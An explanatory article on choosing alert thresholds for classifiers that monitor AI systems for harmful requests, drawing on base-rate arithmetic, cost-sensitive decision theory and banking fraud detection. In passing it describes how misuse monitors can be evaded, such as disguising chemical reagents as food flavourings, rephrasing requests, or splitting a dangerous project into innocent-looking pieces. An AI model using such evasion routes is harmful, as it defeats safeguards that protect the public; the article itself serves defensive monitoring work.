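# Setting alert thresholds for rare harmful requests to AI systems, and what the method used in banking can contribute

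## What an alert threshold decides

A monitoring system gives each request to an AI system a score and raises an alert if the score is at or above a chosen value, called the alert threshold. Companies that offer AI systems to the public run such monitors because a few users ask for help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons, and training the main model to refuse does not stop all of them. The threshold determines how many harmful requests the monitor misses and how many harmless ones trigger an alert.

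### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A misuse classifier produces the number, and it comes in two common designs. One is a separate language model, usually smaller than the main one, that reads the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to guard its Claude models. This classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, because some answers look innocent without the question. For example, an attacker can tell the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings.

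The other design is a probe, a very small model, sometimes just a single weighted sum, that takes the main model's activations as input. Activations are the internal numbers that the main model computes anyway while it processes text, so running a probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has put probes into its Gemini products to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

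The classifier gives each request a score, which is higher when the request looks more harmful. A probe's score often runs from 0 to 1. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors that rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and average several readings. A score of 0.9 means that the classifier ranks the request as more harmful than one with a score of 0.8, but it does not by itself mean a 90% chance of harm.

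The threshold turns the score into a decision. A request that reaches it gets a flag, and the flag may lead to a blocked answer, a handover to a weaker model or a look by a human reviewer. Since a request is either harmful or harmless, and the system either flags it or does not, there are four possible outcomes:

- a correct flag, when the request is harmful and the system flags it;
- a miss (statisticians say "false negative"), when the request is harmful and gets no flag;
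- a false alarm ("false positive"), when the request is harmless and gets a flag anyway;
- a correct pass, when the request is harmless and gets no flag, which is what happens nearly all the time.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold reduces both for a given classifier. Anthropic openly accepted more false alarms in June 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The band was much wider for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, and at first the classifier blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August the company had cut the number of biology requests diverted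 to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic did this by rewriting the rules that define harmful content and retraining the classifier, not by moving the threshold on the same scores. The retrained classifier separated harmful from harmless requests better, and such an improvement can reduce both misses and false alarms.

### Ten million requests

Suppose that an AI system receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are harmful, is then 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the classifier, at its chosen threshold, flags 90% of the harmful requests (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The 0.1% is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The figure of 100 harmful requests is an assumption chosen to make the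 arithmetic easy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | about 10,090 | about 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

Of the roughly 10,090 flagged requests, 90 are harmful. The precision, which is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is therefore about 0.9%. A reviewer would go through about 111 false alarms for every harmful request.

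When harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to 1, a classifier that catches nine in ten harmful requests and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones will be right about only 0.9% of the requests it flags. Most people expect a request flagged by such a classifier to be almost certainly harmful. This mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, comes from judging a flag by the classifier's quality while ignoring how rare harmful requests are. It confuses recall, the share of harmful requests that are flagged (here 90%), with precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful (here about 0.9%).

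The flag is still informative. It raises the chance that a request is harmful nearly 900-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112, but the chance remains low because it started so low.

The relation holds for any base rate. Writing π for the base rate,

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

When π is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so improving recall barely raises precision. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth at the same 90% recall would raise it to about 8%. For half of all flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

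Stefan Axelsson's 2000 article *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied this point to computer security. It opens with the standard medical example, in which a test is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so about 1 record in 50,000 is suspicious. Even if a detector caught every break-in, its false-positive rate would have to be around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

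Axelsson concluded from this that false alarms limit a detection system more than missed attacks do. He acknowledged that the frequencies in the example are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend heavily on them. With the same false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering recall from 100% to 70% reduces the share of alarms that are real only from 66% to 58%. His claim about how people respond to alarms has weaker support. He argued that security officers who keep seeing false alarms will learn to ignore all alarms, including real ones, and that they will tolerate at most about half of alarms being false. The evidence came from control rooms in power stations and factories, because nobody had yet run the experiment with security staff.

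Live AI systems seem to be in a similar position. In December 2025 Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system alongside real traffic to one of the Claude models, and it marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. On 10 million requests that would be 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the 10 million requests were harmful, at most 2% of the refusals could be correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which is why the formula for the best threshold includes that ratio as well as the base rate.

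### Why a good test result can mislead

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is the most familiar measure but the least useful one here. The classifier in the count makes 10,010 errors in 10 million cases, so its accuracy is 99.90%. A program that never flags anything makes only 100 errors, for an accuracy of 99.999%, so by this measure a company would do better with no monitor at all. This happens because accuracy treats a missed request for a weapon and a needless flag on a homework question as equal errors, and harmless requests are so numerous that they largely determine the result.

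Researchers know this and mostly report other measures, often precision or F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either is low). The problem is that they calculate these on benchmarks, fixed sets of labelled test cases, which have to contain plenty of harmful examples to test detection. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of systems that look for hijacked or misbehaving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in test sets that also included normal cases. None of the eleven evaluations tested how changing that share affected the results.

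On a balanced test of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the classifier above raises 900 correct flags and one false alarm, which gives a precision of 99.9% and an F1 of 0.95. On the 10 million requests, precision falls to 0.9% and F1 to about 0.02, although the threshold and the way the classifier treats each request are the same.

Measurements on real detectors show the same drop. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. On English test sets that were about half harmful, its precision was between 96% and 100% in all six categories, and F1 was between 0.92 and 0.96. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the precision that those results can guarantee would fall to between 8% and 20%. This bound is deliberately cautious, and the true figure may well be higher. The bound is low partly because the samples were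 small. In three categories the service raised no false alarms on a little over a hundred harmless messages each, which is still compatible with a false-positive rate of 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With attacks in 2% of sessions, the detector's precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for each correct flag. That 2% is two thousand times the base rate in the count above. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which used language models as judges to look for hidden manipulation in other models' answers, likewise found that the judges' precision was high because the test sets were full of positive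 cases, and that precision had collapsed when positive cases made up 5%.

On a balanced test set, a monitor can get a good F1 score without telling harmful cases from harmless ones. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell from the early steps of a task that it will end in something unethical. Half of its 1,000 cases end that way. One very small language model scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas. Flagging every case would give the same score, because recall would be 100% and precision 50%, and their harmonic mean is two thirds. Three models built specifically as safety filters averaged between 0.17 and 0.26. On the 10 million requests, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.00002.

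Unlike F1, recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the share of requests that are harmful, because recall is calculated only from harmful requests and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones. Pramod and colleagues therefore drop F1 and report recall at a capped false-positive rate. The measure is suitable, but their 10% cap would permit about a million false alarms on 10 million mostly harmless requests, more than any operator could handle.

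A classifier's false-positive rate also depends on which harmless requests it receives. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, to classify cyberattack requests. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 14% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Abbasi and colleagues found that, with the attack rate held at 2%, changing only the share of such lookalikes could move their detector's precision from 0.039 to 0.117. A false-positive rate measured on one product's harmless prompts may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another, and Tuzhykov advises platforms to measure false alarms on their own traffic.

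### Why banks are the natural comparison

Banks have faced this problem for decades. Most card payments are honest and most customers are not laundering money, so a bank's monitoring system also looks for a few bad cases among a very large number of good ones. The two kinds of error are unequal there too, because a missed fraud can cost the whole amount stolen, while a false alarm leads to a phone call or an embarrassed customer at a till. Criminals study the controls and change their methods when a control starts to work, much as people who want to misuse an AI system rephrase a request until it passes. Banks have developed a working practice for choosing thresholds, in which they put a monetary cost on each kind of error and investigators find out, at least some of the time, whether an alert was right. An AI company has the scores and the threshold, but it is much less clear that it has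 the monetary costs or the investigators' findings, so it is uncertain which parts of the banking method it can use.

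## Deriving the threshold from costs and the base rate

The rule that links an alert threshold to costs comes from decision theory. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the version that later work in machine learning usually starts from. The principle is to choose, for each case, the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the average of the possible costs weighted by their probabilities. This can mean acting as if something improbable were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably honest, because the loss would be so large if it were fraudulent.

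### Four costs and one comparison

Elkan puts the costs of the four possible outcomes in a table called a cost matrix. In the symbols below, the first digit is the decision (1 for a flag, 0 for no flag) and the second is the request's true class (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless).

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | c₀₀ (correct pass) | c₀₁ (miss) |
| Flagged | c₁₀ (false alarm) | c₁₁ (correct flag) |

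Suppose that a request has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c₁₀ + p × c₁₁, and letting it through has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c₀₀ + p × c₀₁. Flagging is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × (c₁₀ − c₀₀) ≤ p × (c₀₁ − c₁₁).

The bracket on the left is how much more a false alarm costs than a correct pass. The bracket on the right is how much more a miss costs than a correct flag. Dividing the right bracket by the left one gives the cost ratio R, so the condition becomes p / (1 − p) ≥ 1/R. Solving for p gives the threshold:

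flag when p ≥ p* = 1 / (1 + R).

If the two errors are equally bad, R is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The threshold falls to about 9% if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, about 1% if it is 100 times as bad, and about 0.01% if it is 10,000 times as bad. A company that sets R at 100 should therefore flag a request that has a 2% chance of being harmful, even though it is 98% likely to be harmless.

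The matrix has four entries, but the decision depends only on R. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number, as in a change of currency, does not change R, nor does adding the same amount to every entry.

R uses differences because correct decisions can have costs too. Suppose a miss costs 1,000, a false alarm costs 10, and a correct pass costs nothing. Suppose also that a correct flag costs 200, because some of the people blocked get the same help elsewhere. The flag then saves 800 rather than 1,000, so R is 80 rather than 100.

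Under Elkan's two reasonableness conditions for a cost matrix, a false alarm must cost more than a correct pass (c₁₀ > c₀₀), and a miss must cost more than a correct flag (c₀₁ > c₁₁). If only the first condition fails, wrongly flagging a request costs nothing extra, so the best policy is to flag everything. If only the second fails, correctly flagging a request saves nothing, so the best policy is to flag nothing. The second failure could easily happen in AI monitoring. If flags only go into a log that nobody reads, a correct flag costs the company as much as a miss, and no threshold can make the monitor worth running.

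Elkan left the case where both conditions fail as an exercise. In that case, the formula gives the worst threshold instead of the best, as *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) shows while deriving the same rule for psychology experiments.

### Measuring every cost from the same starting point

It is easy to fill in a cost matrix wrongly. Elkan's example is the German credit dataset, a public collection of loan applicants that came with this matrix:

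| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Loan denied | 0 | 1 |
| Loan approved | 5 | 0 |

The matrix assigns a cost of 0 to correct decisions, 5 to lending to a defaulter, and 1 to turning away a good customer, but it measures these costs against different baselines. The 5 is a loss relative to what the bank had before it decided, while the 1 is a missed profit relative to what the bank could have earned. A bank that denies a loan has the same amount of money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for denying a loan, in the top row, should be equal.

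Elkan checks this with two scenarios of four customers each. In the first, the bank lends to one good customer and one bad one, and denies loans to one of each. It gains 1 from the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so it ends up 4 down. In the second, all four customers get loans and repay, so the bank ends up 4 ahead. These outcomes differ by 8, but the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, which differ by only 6. If costs are measured from the bank's position before the decision, each denial costs 0, the bad loan costs 5 and each good loan costs −1. The totals are then 4 and −4, which correctly differ by 8.

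The mistake does not change the cut-off. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that adding a constant to one column of the matrix changes no decision, because the rule uses only the difference within each column. The two German matrices differ by such a constant, so with either one the bank should deny a loan when the chance of default is at least 1/6. The flawed matrix does misstate how much money the bank makes, which matters when the bank is deciding whether the scoring system is worth its price. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, still uses the five-to-one ratio to teach threshold setting.

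Mixed baselines change the cut-off when they lead someone to count the same money twice. Suppose an analyst enters the lost profit as a cost of 1 for denying a good customer and also enters the profit as −1 for approving one. The difference between denying and approving a good customer is then 2 instead of 1, so R falls from 5 to 2.5, and the bank denies loans only above a 29% chance of default instead of 17%. An AI company would make the same mistake if it counted a subscriber's fee both as a loss when a false alarm drives the subscriber away and as a gain when the request passes. Elkan advises accounting in benefits, all measured from the situation just before the decision.

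### Where the base rate enters

The formula 1/(1 + R) does not contain the base rate π because p already reflects it. A calibrated score of 1% means that 1 in 100 requests with that score is harmful, and that proportion depends on how rare harmful requests are overall. If they become rarer, the same text should get a lower calibrated score, and fewer requests will reach the same threshold. The formula is therefore consistent with the arithmetic of the 10 million requests, where the rarity of harmful requests mattered more than almost anything else.

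The raw scores of a probe or a classifier carry no such meaning. What a raw score does provide is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that score occurs among harmful requests than among harmless ones. Bayes' rule combines it with the base rate:

p / (1 − p) = likelihood ratio × π / (1 − π).

Flagging pays when the left side is at least 1/R, so on raw scores the rule is

flag when the likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − π) / (πR).

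A threshold on raw scores depends on the base rate, so it should be raised when harmful requests become rarer. If the scores are calibrated and kept up to date, they already reflect the change, and the threshold should stay the same. Scores calibrated on last year's traffic are no longer calibrated once the base rate has changed, and treating them as if they were leads to the wrong threshold.

A cut-off on the likelihood ratio is also the best form of rule. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of diagnostic testing, states the standard result that such a cut-off achieves the highest recall for any given false-positive rate and the lowest expected cost, whatever the two errors cost. A threshold on the raw score gives the same decisions as long as a higher score always goes with a higher likelihood ratio.

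### A worked example with two bell curves

Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless requests follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful requests follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 4. This is a good classifier, with an AUROC of 0.998.

The likelihood ratio at a score s is the height of the harmful curve divided by the height of the harmless one, which works out as e^(4(s − 2)). At s = 2, halfway between the means, the ratio is 1 and the score is no evidence either way. Each further point multiplies the ratio by about 55. Setting the ratio equal to (1 − π)/(πR) and solving for s gives the best threshold:

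s* = 2 + ln[(1 − π) / (πR)] / 4.

Maniscalco and colleagues derive the same expression for any two normal curves of equal spread. In their version, the distance between the means replaces the 4, and scores are measured from the midpoint. The table applies the formula to three cases.

| Base rate | R | Threshold on probability | Threshold on score | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
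| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.99% | 2.58 | 92% | 0.5% | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.99% | 3.73 | 61% | 0.01% | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.58 | 92% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Between the first row and the second, harmful requests become a hundred times rarer and nothing else changes. The threshold on the probability stays the same, but the threshold on the raw score rises from 2.58 to 3.73, so the monitor misses 39% of harmful requests instead of 8%. The costs justify the extra misses. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 100, and 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, the threshold of 3.73 produces about 970 false alarms and 39 misses, for a total cost of about 4,900. Keeping the threshold at 2.58, which was optimal at the higher base rate, would reduce the misses to about 8 but raise false alarms to about 50,000, for a total of about 51,000. That is about five times the cost of having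 no monitor, since missing all 100 harmful requests would cost 10,000.

In the third row the cost ratio rises to 10,000 and the threshold returns to 2.58. When harmful requests are rare, 1 − π is so close to 1 that the cut-off on the likelihood ratio is practically 1/(πR), so only the product of π and R matters. Ling and Sheng point out that doubling the share of harmful cases has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one. The product is the expected harm from leaving a random request unflagged, measured in false alarms, and it equals 0.1 in both the first and third rows. A company could in principle estimate it directly, as the total harm that flagging could avoid divided by the number of requests, without knowing either factor well. A tenfold error in the product moves the threshold by 0.58 points in this example.

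Rows with the same product can differ widely in precision. The first and third rows both have a threshold of 2.58 and produce about 50,000 false alarms per 10 million requests, but the monitor catches about 9,200 harmful requests in the first and only 92 in the third. Precision falls from 16% to 0.2%, although both thresholds are optimal for their costs. Low precision alone therefore does not show that a threshold is badly set. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, 540 false alarms for each correct flag are acceptable, at least in theory.

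Precision can also mislead in the other direction, because it averages over all flagged requests, while the rule concerns those right at the threshold. In the first row, 16% of flagged requests are harmful, but only about 1% of requests that score exactly 2.58 are. An operator who lowered the threshold because 16% is above the required probability of 1% would add requests that are not worth flagging.

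The example assumes better separation than most classifiers achieve. If the means were only 2 apart, the AUROC would still be high, at 0.92, but with a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and R at 100, the best threshold would catch fewer than 1% of harmful requests. Few scores would be strong enough evidence to outweigh the low base rate, so it would be best to flag almost nothing. Maniscalco and colleagues note that the best cut-off generally becomes extreme when the two curves overlap heavily and one class is much rarer. Real scores also may not follow bell curves, and a threshold of 3.73 depends on the far tail of the harmless curve, where the bell shape is most likely to be wrong.

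### The slope of the ROC curve

Engineers often choose a threshold by looking at a ROC curve, a graph that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. The cost rule picks out a single point on it. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write the expected cost per case as

π × (1 − recall) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm.

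All points on the graph with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope (1 − π)/(πR), which is also the cut-off on the likelihood ratio. Lowering the threshold slightly flags a few more harmful requests and a few more harmless ones, so both recall and the false-positive rate rise. The increase in recall divided by the increase in the false-positive rate is the slope of the curve, and it is also the likelihood ratio at that score. The best threshold is where the curve just touches the highest of these lines, because there the slope of the curve equals the slope of the line.

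Provost and Fawcett take a case where harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 5 to 1. With equal error costs, the slope is 5, which favours a threshold near the bottom left of the graph, where there are few alerts. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope falls to 1/5 and the best point moves far up the curve. The slopes are much steeper for AI misuse. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and an R of 100, the slope is about 1,000, so one extra false alarm per 100,000 harmless requests is worth accepting only if it raises recall by at least a percentage point. This region is squeezed too tightly against the left edge of an ordinary ROC graph to be readable.

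The graph also shows which thresholds are never the best choice, whatever the costs and base rate. Where the curve has a dent, these are the points that lie below a straight line joining two other points on the curve. Provost and Fawcett therefore keep only the outer boundary, called the convex hull.

Two common ways of choosing a threshold don't state any costs, but each implies a cost ratio that few companies would defend if it were made explicit. Youden's index, popular in medicine, selects the threshold where recall minus the false-positive rate is highest. The slope at that point is 1, so R must equal (1 − π)/π. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* criticises the index because this ratio changes whenever the same test is used on a population with a different base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the implied ratio is about 100,000. In the two-bell-curve example, the index puts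 the threshold at 2, which would produce roughly 227,000 false alarms on 10 million requests. The second method, maximising accuracy, is equivalent to setting R to 1. The threshold then rises to 4.88, and the monitor catches 19 of the 100 harmful requests with about 5 false alarms.

### Converting scores from one base rate to another

Developers usually train a misuse classifier on data with far more harmful examples than real traffic contains, so even a score that was well calibrated on the training data is much too high in use. Elkan's second theorem corrects it. If p is the right probability at an old base rate b, the right probability at a new base rate b' is

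p' = b'(p − pb) / (b − pb + b'p − bb').

The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by b'/(1 − b') and divided by b/(1 − b). Suppose a classifier trained on half harmful and half harmless requests gives a request a 99% chance of being harmful, or odds of 99 to 1. With a true base rate of 1 in 100,000, the odds become about 99 to 100,000 and the probability is about 0.1%. At an R of 100 the threshold is about 1%, so this request should pass. It would be flagged only if the classifier's original score were at least 99.9%.

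Banks use the same correction. *The Law of Total Odds* (2013) describes its use in credit rating, where a bank has a scoring model and estimates the overall default rate separately. The simplest adjustment can produce probabilities above 100%, a problem the odds version avoids. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the form for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

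The correction is exact only if the share of harmful requests changes but the requests within each class still resemble earlier ones. This is a strong assumption. Kramár and colleagues found that harmless security questions set off false alarms far more often than ordinary coding prompts do. If more security researchers started using a product, the converted probabilities would therefore be wrong even if the company knew the new base rate exactly.

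Another way to build costs into a classifier is to change its training data. Elkan's first theorem shows that to make a classifier with a built-in threshold of 50% behave as if its threshold were p*, you multiply the number of harmless training examples by p*/(1 − p*), which equals 1/R. If R is 100, that means keeping one harmless example in a hundred. But Elkan found that such rebalancing barely changed the classifiers that the standard methods of the time produced, and so recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards instead.

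*Misaligned by Design* (2025) supports this with results from modern neural networks. On chest X-rays and a standard collection of small images, models trained without cost weights, with their predictions adjusted for costs afterwards, beat models trained on the weighted objective, even when success was measured by that objective. The paper's explanation is that weighting inflates the preferred class, so the model gains less, in most cases, from telling the classes apart. Adjusting for costs after training also lets a company that revises R recompute the threshold without training a new model.

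### What the rule assumes

The algebra is not in dispute, but it only gives the best threshold under four assumptions, and AI monitoring strains all of them.

The first assumption is that scores are calibrated, or that someone knows the likelihood ratios. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a single fixed threshold only requires the score to be right at that point and to place cases correctly above or below it. If the score is wrong there, the benefit of deriving the threshold from costs can vanish. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) works through a medical screening example in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3. Using 1/3 instead of 1/2 cuts expected costs by 17%, and the saving comes from patients with a 40% chance of disease. An overconfident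 model that gives these patients a 23% chance never flags them, so the whole saving is lost.

One can avoid the problem by trying out thresholds on labelled data and keeping the one with the lowest cost. In Sheng and Ling's *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, which used decision trees, a threshold found this way beat the formula on 9 of 12 datasets. But their cost ratios went no higher than 20 to 1, and their rarest class made up 6% of cases. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested more extreme ratios on models that either act on their own classification or pass the case to a person. When a wrong action cost ten times as much as a review, the formula did almost as well as a searched threshold for a well-calibrated model, at 0.248 per item against 0.234. At 100 to 1, the searched threshold depended on a handful of errors, and for one model it cost 0.90 per item against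 0.59 for the formula. Recalibrating did not reliably help at that ratio. For another model, a standard one-parameter correction raised the cost from 0.83 to 1.01, though the increase came from making five errors instead of one across 1,000 items.

The threshold for misuse monitoring is even lower, at a probability of 0.01% when R is 10,000. Checking that one in 10,000 requests with this score is harmful would take about 100,000 labelled requests with scores close to it, to find ten harmful ones.

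The rule also assumes that the costs are known and the same for every case. Even in Elkan's card example they vary, because approving a fraudulent payment costs the amount of that payment, so banks have to adapt the rule. Provost and Fawcett add that companies seldom know their costs precisely and that in fraud detection the costs shift with staffing and reimbursement. Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of missing a request about a biological weapon, so setting that threshold requires methods that work when costs are unknown.

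Third, the costs must add up across cases, so that a thousand false alarms are a thousand times as bad as one. But reviewers who can handle 1,000 flags a day will fall behind if they get 50,000, and each new false alarm may then delay a correct flag. Misses don't simply add up either. An attacker may split a dangerous project into twenty innocent-looking requests. Missing one of them may do no harm if the monitor catches the others, but missing all twenty may be a disaster.

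Finally, the rule assumes that the threshold does not affect the base rate. Provost and Fawcett report that the amount of fraud changes from month to month. Updating π accounts for such changes, but not for people responding to the threshold itself. If a stricter threshold drives misusers to another company's model, harmful requests become rarer and the best threshold rises. If the misusers stay and learn to phrase their requests to score lower, the harmful curve moves towards the harmless one, and the likelihood ratios used to set the threshold become out of date.

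## How banks set thresholds for card fraud

The cost rule is easiest to apply to card fraud, because the main cost of a miss is the amount of the payment. The cost ratio and the best threshold therefore differ from one payment to the next.

### A threshold for every amount

In Elkan's example, x is the size of a payment in dollars. The table shows what the bank gains from each outcome, so losses are negative.

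| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +20 | −20 |
| Approve | −x | +0.02x |

Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount because the bank is liable for it, while approving an honest payment earns the bank 2% of the amount. Refusing an honest payment annoys the customer, which Elkan counts as a $20 loss. He counts refusing a fraudulent payment as a $20 gain, because it may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest.

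If the probability of fraud is p, refusing is worth 20p − 20(1 − p) on average, and approving is worth 0.02x(1 − p) − xp. Refusing is at least as good when

p × (20 + x) ≥ (1 − p) × (20 + 0.02x).

The cost ratio R is therefore (20 + x) / (20 + 0.02x), and the general formula 1/(1 + R) becomes

p* = (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

| Payment | R | Refuse if the chance of fraud is at least |
|---|---|---|
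| $10 | 1.5 | 40% |
| $100 | 5.5 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 25.5 | 4% |
| $10,000 | 45.5 | 2% |

With these figures, the bank should approve a $30 payment with a 10% chance of fraud and refuse a $3,000 payment with a 3% chance. The threshold never falls below about 2%, however large the payment, because the bank's 2% fee grows with the possible loss and keeps R below 50.

If the threshold varies with the transaction amount, the scores must also be accurate over a wider range than a single fixed threshold requires. A bank that follows Elkan's example needs accurate probabilities everywhere from 2% to 50%.

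### Savings on real payments

Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten (2015), in *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees*, tested the idea on 236,735 card payments from a large European processing company, of which 1.5% were fraudulent. Their cost matrix is simpler than Elkan's. A miss costs the amount of the payment, and every alert costs the same administrative fee, whether it is right or wrong, because someone has to investigate it either way. The bank should then flag a payment when

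p × amount ≥ cost of an investigation.

If an investigation cost €5, a €20 payment would need a 25% chance of fraud to be worth flagging, and a €1,000 payment only 0.5%. The threshold keeps falling toward zero as payments get larger, because the matrix leaves out the customer's annoyance and the bank's lost fee. Of the €1,000 payments right at the threshold, 199 in 200 would be honest, so a bank that cared about those customers would set the threshold higher.

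Correa Bahnsen and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on half of the payments and tested them on a quarter, repeating this 50 times. They compared the classifiers' ordinary decisions with decisions that used the same models' probabilities together with each payment's own costs. They measured success by savings, the percentage by which a classifier reduces costs compared with having no detection system. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020), which also computes a separate threshold for each payment, notes that if investigations were free, savings would equal the share of the stolen money that the system catches.

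| Classifier | Savings, ordinary | Savings, with costs | F1, ordinary | F1, with costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1% | 46% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Decision tree | 32% | 60% | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Random forest | 33% | 64% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, saved almost twice as much money with no change in its F1. The single tree also saved almost twice as much, but its F1 fell by more than half. F1 gives a missed €5 fraud the same weight as a missed €5,000 fraud, so it is a poor guide to which system a bank should buy.

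The best result, 73%, came from a group of trees that also took the amounts into account during training. In the chest X-ray experiments in *Misaligned by Design*, it worked better to account for how serious each kind of error is only after training. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because those experiments compared neural networks trained in two ways, while the 2015 study compared different kinds of tree model. Most of the improvement over the ordinary random forest came from using the right threshold for each payment, which required no new training method.

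The amount of a single payment can understate the loss from missing a fraud. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns that systems that consider only the amount may overlook the first frauds on a stolen card. A system with a €5 investigation cost will never flag a thief's first purchase of €3, even at a 99% chance of fraud, although catching it would let the bank block the card before larger purchases. Elkan's $20 reward for refusing a fraud accounts for this only roughly. A bank could instead set the cost of a missed fraud at the amount the thief can still expect to spend on the card.

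Some recent work still uses one cost ratio for all payments. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, sets the cost of a miss at 50 and the cost of a false alarm at 1, and describes these numbers as an experimental assumption, not an estimate of real banking costs. The threshold with the lowest cost on its validation set caught 85 of 98 frauds with 34 false alarms, for a total cost of 684. The 13 misses made up 650 of that total, so a few frauds largely determined the threshold.

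### Correcting scores after undersampling

Because fraud is rare, developers often undersample, which means they train the classifier on a balanced sample that keeps all the frauds and discards most of the legitimate payments. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) undersampled for every tree in their random forests, using data in which about 0.2% of payments were fraudulent. Undersampling makes the classifier's probabilities far too high for real traffic.

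The correction is a special case of Elkan's formula for changing the base rate. If the sample keeps a share β of the honest payments and the classifier gives a probability pₛ, the corrected probability is

p = βpₛ / (βpₛ − pₛ + 1).

The correction multiplies the classifier's odds by β. With fraud at 0.2%, a balanced sample keeps about 1 honest payment in 500, so β is 0.002 and a score of 90% means a true chance of fraud of only 1.8%. In Elkan's example, the threshold for a $1,000 payment is about 4%, which corresponds to an uncorrected score of 95%. A bank that applied the 4% threshold to uncorrected scores would refuse some customers whose true chance of fraud was below 1 in 10,000.

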